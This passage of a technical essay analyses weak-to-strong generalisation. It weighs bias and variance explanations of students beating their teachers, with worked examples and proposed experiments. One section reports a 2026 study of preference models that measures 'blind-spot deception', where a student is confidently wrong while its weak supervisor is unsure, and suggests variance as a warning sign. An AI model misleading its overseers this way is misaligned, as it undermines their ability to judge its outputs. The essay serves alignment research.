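|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.0020 | 0.0028 |
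| 50% | 50% | 0.0056 | 0.0028 |

When the minority makes up half of the student's data, the teacher's least reliable weight has as much influence as its most reliable one. The student does worse than its teacher on test data with the original mix. It still beats its teacher on test data where both groups are equally common, because the teacher's unreliable weight also counts for more there. Balancing the unlabelled data can therefore make a student reproduce more of its teacher's noise.

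Liu and colleagues report that experiments on image benchmarks with misleading backgrounds and other spurious cues agree with their theory. As a remedy, they propose retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This improved results consistently across ten pairs of models and doesn't require labels for which group each image belongs to.

Their theory covers a teacher whose background weights are noisy, but not one that would call every cow in a desert a camel however many labels it was trained on. A student can avoid that systematic error only if its features do not let it reproduce the teacher's rule, as in the chest X-ray example.

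### The same error, but a different value to the student

Even when the overlap is hard to measure, a teacher's accuracy is not an adequate substitute for it, as Li and Cai show with a small example. Two teachers have excess risks of 8 and 2, for an average of 5. One teacher's error lies in a single direction that the student can represent, and the other's lies in a single direction that it cannot. The student would have a risk of 2 even with unlimited true labels, because part of the truth lies outside its features.

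A student trained on one teacher has a risk of 2 plus whatever part of that teacher's error it can represent.

| | Teacher's risk | Student's risk if it can represent only the smaller error | Student's risk if it can represent only the larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Second teacher | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 6 |

In the first case, the less accurate teacher produces the better student. In the second, the more accurate teacher does, and the students are on average worse than their teachers. Each teacher's risk is the same in both cases.

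More generally, if a teacher has risk R and the student's risk with unlimited true labels is A, then the student's risk with that teacher's labels can be anything from A to A + R. Here A is 2, so a teacher with a risk of 5 could produce a student with a risk anywhere from 2 to 7.

### What unlabelled data leave open

Li and Cai explain why comparing teachers' predictions on more unlabelled inputs cannot, in general, show which case holds. If we add any function h to the truth f and subtract h from every teacher's error, the predictions stay the same, because each prediction is the truth plus the teacher's error. Comparing teachers can therefore reveal how their errors differ, but not an error that they all share. The measurements on language models suggest that such shared errors are common.

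In the earlier example with three coin flips, the student either lost or gained depending on the truth. Adding a second teacher that predicts −2u + z − v does not make it easier to tell which will happen. In each of the two cases, the student gains 3 by learning from one teacher and loses 1 by learning from the other, but we cannot tell from the predictions which teacher will help. The best mixture of pseudo-labels gives the first teacher a weight of 5/8 in one case and 3/8 in the other. Without any true labels, no method can predict whether the student will gain better than chance in both cases.

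Knowing something about how the teachers were made can help. If each teacher is a known linear function of the truth, such as an exact least-squares fit on known features, its predictions restrict what the truth can be. Nobody has such equations for language models.

A small set of true labels, Li and Cai's remedy for a single teacher, can settle the question. The number of true labels needed to decide whether one teacher's labels will help grows with the noise variance divided by the square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number needed.

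With several teachers, the number of true labels needed depends on how much the parts that the student drops have in common. Li and Cai simulated judging every teacher correctly, allowing a 10% chance of any mistake. When the dropped parts were identical, about 100 to 110 true labels were enough, whether there were 2 teachers or 256. When they were unrelated, the number needed rose from 175 with 2 teachers to 749 with 256.

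Choosing how to weight the teachers also takes fewer labels than training the student would. With m teachers and n true labels, the expected excess risk from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however many features the student has. With five teachers and 100 true labels whose mean square is 1, this excess risk is at most 0.04.

These labels must cover the inputs on which the teachers differ. If one kind of input makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it. The results also assume squared error and a student whose predictions are linear in its labels, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

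### Measuring the share that the student copies

The most direct test is to measure how much of a teacher's error the student reproduces. Take the same N inputs and train one copy of the student on the teacher's pseudo-labels and another on true labels. For a least-squares student, the difference between their predictions is exactly what the student would have learned from the teacher's error e alone. The inherited share is then

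(mean squared difference between the two students)/(teacher's excess risk).

As N grows, this value falls towards the share of the teacher's error that the student can represent. If the value stays close to 1, averaging can remove almost none of that error, so any substantial gain must have another cause. If it falls close to 0, the student can represent almost none of the error.

Measured labels contain noise, so one would need to subtract their noise variance from the teacher's measured error before dividing. For a fully fine-tuned network, the difference between the two students is no longer exactly a fit to e, but one can measure the same ratio. Both students should train until further steps have no effect, since early stopping could also keep the ratio low.

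This share includes systematic errors as well as noise. To isolate the noise, one could train two teachers on the same n inputs with independently measured labels, then train a student on each teacher's predictions for the same N inputs. If all the models are linear, the two teachers differ only because of label noise, and the two students differ only by the part of that noise passed on to them. The mean squared difference between the students, divided by that between the teachers, estimates the share of the teacher's variance that remains in a student. With unlimited pseudo-labels and Gaussian features, the ratio of the expected values of these two differences is d_sw/d_w, which Dong and colleagues tried to estimate by rotating the features.

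## Does variance dominate in practice?

A student may avoid nearly all of its teacher's training noise and still improve little on the teacher if noise was only a small part of the teacher's error. The variance theorem assumes that noise is the larger part of that error. Dong and colleagues support this assumption with a simulation and with three real datasets to which they added label noise.

### How large is the signal in the simulation?

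Each simulated input has 20,000 independent Gaussian coordinates xᵢ, each with variance 1. The ground truth is the sum of θᵢxᵢ/√i over the first 300 coordinates, where θ is a random unit vector with 20,000 entries. The student uses coordinates 1 to 100, and the teacher uses a block of 200 neighbouring coordinates. The block's position sets its overlap with the student's coordinates. Coordinates 91 to 290 give a correlation dimension d_sw of 10, and coordinates 11 to 210 give 90.

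With label noise of variance σ² = 0.01, the measured risks over 40 runs followed the formulas. At the low overlap, the student beat both its teacher and direct training when n was moderate and N was large, but direct training overtook it as n grew. At the high overlap, the student beat only its teacher. With σ² = 0.0004, roughly the sum of the two approximation errors, the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that variance reduction is a key advantage of learning from a weak teacher.

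They do not compare these risks with the size of the signal, but it follows from their set-up. Each θᵢ² averages 1/20,000, so the truth has a mean square of

E[f²] = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/300)/20,000 = 6.28/20,000 ≈ 0.00031.

This is also the risk of predicting zero for every input. The label noise of 0.01 is 32 times as large. At the low overlap, the approximation errors are about 0.00026 for the teacher and 0.00005 for the student, consistent with the paper's statement that their sum is less than 0.0004. Both are much smaller than the label noise, as the theorem requires, but the teacher's features fail to capture 81% of the signal.

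With 1,001 true labels, this teacher has a risk of about 0.0028, nine times that of predicting zero. A student trained on 10,000 of its pseudo-labels has a risk of about 0.00046, a sixth of the teacher's but still higher than that of predicting zero. The student could learn little from this teacher because the ten coordinates they share carry less than 2% of the signal.

The same formulas give the number of true labels the teacher needs to be better than nothing, and the number at which the student stops beating it. Both are averages over θ with unlimited pseudo-labels.

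| σ² | d_sw | Teacher beats predicting zero above n = | Student beats teacher below n = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 35,400 | 36,900 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 13,800 | 30,400 |
| 0.0004 | 10 | 2,450 | 2,550 |
| 0.0004 | 90 | 950 | 1,900 |

At the low overlap, the two thresholds are nearly equal. The student drops 190 of the teacher's 200 directions, and with them nearly all the signal the teacher learned. Its predictions are then close to zero, so it beats the teacher under almost the same conditions as predicting zero would. The dropped directions also explain the failures at low noise, because once the teacher has enough labels, they contain more signal than noise.

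The high overlap leaves a wide range of n in which a student should beat a teacher that has learned something, but direct training is much better than either in that range. At n = 20,000 and σ² = 0.01, the risk is 0.00011 for direct training, 0.00025 for the student and 0.00027 for the teacher.

The simulation therefore confirms that noise in the teacher's labels passes through two least-squares fits in the amounts the theorem gives. Its headline case, with low overlap and high noise, shows a student improving on a useful teacher only if n was above 35,400, and direct training already overtakes that student at about 3,600 labels.

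A small change to the simulation would make it a better test. If the truth lay entirely in the ten shared coordinates and had a mean square of 1, with the same noise and sample sizes, the formulas predict a risk of 0.0025 for the teacher and 0.00015 for the student. Both would be excellent models, and the student would still be far better. The theorem gives no reason to expect this simulation to fail, but running it would show the claimed effect in a case where it matters.

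### Adding noise to real labels

Dong and colleagues added random noise to the age labels in the UTKFace age-estimation task, where a CLIP student learned from ResNet teachers. The student then recovered more of the performance gap, and its advantage over direct training grew. They found the same pattern in two classification tasks when they flipped some of the labels at random.

| | Coloured handwritten digits | Phrases from film reviews |
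|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the digit 0–4 or 5–9? | Is the phrase positive or negative? |
| Training and test examples | 63,000 and 7,000 | 63,000 and 4,349 |
| Student, with intrinsic dimension | DINOv2-S14, 28 | Electra, 700 |
| Teacher, with intrinsic dimension | ResNet101, 121 | BERT-Medium, 4,000 |
| What training adjusts | Final linear layer | Whole network |

For the film reviews, they flipped 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the labels. The relative noise grows faster than the share of flipped labels. If the labels are +1 and −1, flipping a share p of them shrinks the average label for a positive phrase from 1 to 1 − 2p and gives it a variance of 4p(1 − p). Divided by the square of that average, the variance is 0.56 at 10% and 5.25 at 30%, so three times as many flips produce about nine times the relative noise. The right answer is still the more likely one at every level, so a model that averages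 well enough can still find it.

Dong and colleagues trained the film-review students with the 2023 loss, which rewards confidence in the student's own answers. This loss gives less weight to the teacher's labels, which should help more when those labels are worse. Some of the growth in the gain may therefore come from the loss, and the experiment does not isolate the loss's contribution. The digit results are cleaner evidence in this respect because training there used ordinary cross-entropy.

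These experiments show that students can remove noise from a real teacher, but not that noise was responsible for the gain before any was added. Suppose a teacher's risk is 0.40, all of it systematic error, the student's is 0.30, and the ceiling's is zero. The student recovers 25% of the gap. If added label noise then gives the teacher a variance of 0.40, and the student retains a tenth of it, the teacher's risk rises to 0.80 and the student's to 0.34, so the student recovers 58%. The share recovered more than doubles, as the variance account predicts, even though that account explains none of the original 25%.

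Adding noise to the labels would be more informative if the researchers reported the gain as a difference in risk. In the linear theory, that difference is linear in the variance of the added noise, and multiplying the slope by the variance of the noise already in the labels gives the contribution of that original noise. For example, suppose the gain is 0.10 with no added noise and 0.22 with added noise of variance 1, so the slope is 0.12. If the original noise has variance 0.8, it accounts for 0.096 of the original gain of 0.10, but if its variance is 0.1, it accounts for only 0.012. The experiment would give the same results in both cases, so telling them apart requires an independent estimate of the original noise, such as one from having several people label the same inputs.

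Some evidence from UTKFace also does not depend on added noise. As the number of true labels n grew, the student's error fell more slowly than the error of direct training or the ceiling, and the student recovered a smaller share of the gap. This fits what the theorem predicts when the gain comes largely from reducing variance.

It is weaker evidence that the variance comes from *label noise*. The part of the truth that the teacher's features cannot represent also disturbs its fit, and that disturbance shrinks as n grows too. The gain would still fall even if the ages in UTKFace were perfectly accurate. The researchers also fitted these teachers with almost no penalty, although some had 2,048 features. An ordinary ridge penalty would have reduced the variance.

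### A model that teaches its own copy

An earlier result comes from self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, train both with the same ridge penalty λ on the same inputs. The student's target is ξ times the teacher's predictions plus 1 − ξ times the original noisy labels. When ξ = 1, the student is trained on pseudo-labels alone.

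The error in the weights can be calculated separately for each direction of the input data. Let c be λ divided by the total squared size of the training inputs along that direction. Full imitation multiplies the variance from label noise by 1/(1 + c)² and the squared bias by ((2 + c)/(1 + c))². At c = 1, the variance falls to a quarter and the squared bias rises by a factor of 2.25, so the student beats its teacher only if the teacher's variance was more than 5/3 of its squared bias. With noise-free labels, there is no variance to remove, and the student is always worse.

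This procedure reduces variance through regularisation, because it applies the penalty twice. It has no fresh inputs to average over, and the two models use the same features. As λ approaches zero, the variance factor approaches 1 and the bias vanishes in every direction that the data cover, so the student becomes a copy of the teacher. Imitation helps only if the teacher's penalty is too small for the amount of noise, which is essentially the condition in Moniri and Hassani's ridge analysis.

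With enough noise, the best ξ exceeds 1, so the student should move *away* from the labels it was given. Das and Sanghavi corrupted 30% or 50% of the labels in several classification datasets and found that values above 1 worked better than any between 0 and 1.

Their classification experiments also included the case ξ = 1. The student had no advantage over its teacher when the labels were uncorrupted, and its advantage grew steadily with the amount of corruption. This supports the variance account better than the noise tests of Dong and colleagues do, because there was no gain on uncorrupted labels for another mechanism to explain. But the student and teacher had identical architectures, so the experiments could hardly test the main rival explanation, that a student drops its teacher's systematic errors because it cannot express them. A student with the same features as its teacher can express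 the same errors, so the result does not show how much such errors matter between a small model and a large one.

### Gains where the labels are clean

In slides from April 2025, Dong and colleagues rank the language tasks in the original OpenAI study as the easiest, followed by chess puzzles and then reward modelling. Students did better on the easier tasks. Dong and colleagues propose that variance explains how a student can gain on an easy task, where both models have low approximation errors.

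Ordering the tasks by label noise gives a different ranking. People often disagree about which of two chatbot replies is better, so reward modelling should have the noisiest labels of the three, yet its students recovered the smallest share of the gap. Chess puzzles have a definite best move, so their labels contain very little noise, but students still recovered a good part of the gap when student and labeller were close in size.

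The first half of this comparison is not a strong objection, because preferences may be hard to represent as well as noisy, and the theorem guarantees a gain only where variance outweighs the approximation errors. The chess results are harder to reconcile with the theorem. If σ² is close to zero, so is all the variance in the theorem, and the gain must have another source.

One possibility is a broader kind of variance. A teacher trained on a different sample of puzzles, or from a different random start, would make different mistakes even if every label were right. That variation counts as bias in the theorem, but a student could still average some of it away. Another possibility is that the teacher is too small for the task, so every teacher of its size makes the same mistakes. Nobody has measured the approximation errors of these models, which are assumed to be low in the slides.

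Charikar and colleagues, Medvedev and colleagues, and Oh and colleagues show in theory that a student can, for several reasons, beat a teacher trained on correct labels. On real text, Xu and colleagues found that bias far exceeded variance, even broadly defined, in students trained on Amazon reviews. This is the most direct evidence against variance as the main source of error in language models, but it describes the students, which might have little variance because they have dropped most of their teachers' variance.

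### A study of preference models

*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) reports bias and variance for models trained on human preferences, and its figures seem to overwhelmingly support the variance explanation. The experiments used Llama models and two datasets in which people had chosen the safer or less harmful of two replies. Each teacher learned from 5,000 human choices and relabelled another 5,000 for its student. Teacher and student were each trained by either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, giving eight settings across the two datasets.

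The teachers' squared bias was between 0.000002 and 0.00007, and their variance between 0.015 and 0.050, hundreds or thousands of times as large. However, these quantities differ from the ones in dispute:

- The variance is the spread over three rounds of relabelling, with fresh samples from the same trained teacher. Osooli and colleagues did not retrain the teacher on other labels, so its training noise is the same in every round.
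- In place of the true reward, they used the teacher's own confidence on pairs ordered by the human choice. The bias is thus the gap between two averages of the same model's confidence. A teacher could be systematically wrong about the replies and still have almost no bias by this measure.

Osooli and colleagues' main result concerns what they call blind-spot deception, the share of the student's errors in which the student is confidently wrong while the teacher is unsure. Across the eight settings, this share had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the student's variance, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. They suggest using high variance as an early warning, but describe the evidence as exploratory.

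This experiment doesn't help explain why students beat their teachers, because there is little sign that its students learned the task. On the 5,000 held-out pairs, they gave the reply that people had rejected a higher average log-probability per word between 47% and 56% of the time, which is close to chance. This measure may be a poor guide to what a trained model would write, but a study of where the gains come from still needs students that show gains.

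### Retraining the teacher many times

Resolving the dispute requires measuring how much lower the student's bias and variance each are than the teacher's. An experiment on a regression task could run as follows.

1. Draw R label sets for the teacher, and train one teacher on each.
2. Let every teacher label the same N fresh inputs, and train one student on each set of pseudo-labels. Keep the student's initialisation and the order of its data the same every time, so that differences between students come only from their teachers.
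3. Record all the predictions on a common test set. At each test input, the spread of the R teachers around their average estimates the teacher's variance. The spread of the R students estimates the student's.
4. Compare the average teacher and the average student with the test labels. The difference between their mean squared errors estimates how much bias the student has lost. Noise in the test labels adds the same amount to both errors on average, so it cancels.

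An average over R runs still contains 1/R of the variance, which makes the estimated bias too large. Suppose the teacher's risk consists of a bias of 0.12 and a variance of 0.08, and the student's consists of a bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.02. Lower variance then accounts for 0.06 of the total gain of 0.08. With 20 runs, the estimated biases would be 0.124 and 0.101, so the estimated reduction in bias would be 0.023 instead of 0.020 unless the researchers corrected for the remaining variance.

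The variance they measure depends on how they draw the label sets. To match the theorem, they should keep the teacher's inputs fixed and redraw only the labels, which requires several independent labels for each input. The film-review phrases would suit this because three people rated each one, so a new label set could take one rating per phrase at random. Redrawing the inputs as well would add the broader variance that may matter in chess, and running both versions would show how large each kind is. For new inputs, separate samples are better than repeated draws with replacement from one dataset, because a set drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and exaggerates the variance.

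Classification needs a measure other than accuracy, which does not split into bias and variance in this way. One can use the squared error of the predicted probabilities, or the KL divergence if one averages the log probabilities, as in the theory of Xu and colleagues.

A loss that was mostly variance would support Dong and colleagues, while mostly bias would support the view that the student cannot represent its teacher's mistakes. Regularisation could raise bias but reduce variance by more, as in Moniri and Hassani's ridge example. A student that lacks some of the features it needs can produce the same pattern, so distinguishing the two would also require varying the penalty or the length of training.

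Variance reduction should account for less of the student's gain as the teacher is trained on more true labels. If the reduction in variance is 0.06 with 1,000 labels and falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of labels, while the reduction in bias stays at 0.02, the two are equal at about 3,000 labels. Above that number, most of the gain would come from the reduction in bias. Running the experiment at several values of n would show where the two are equal for each pair of models.
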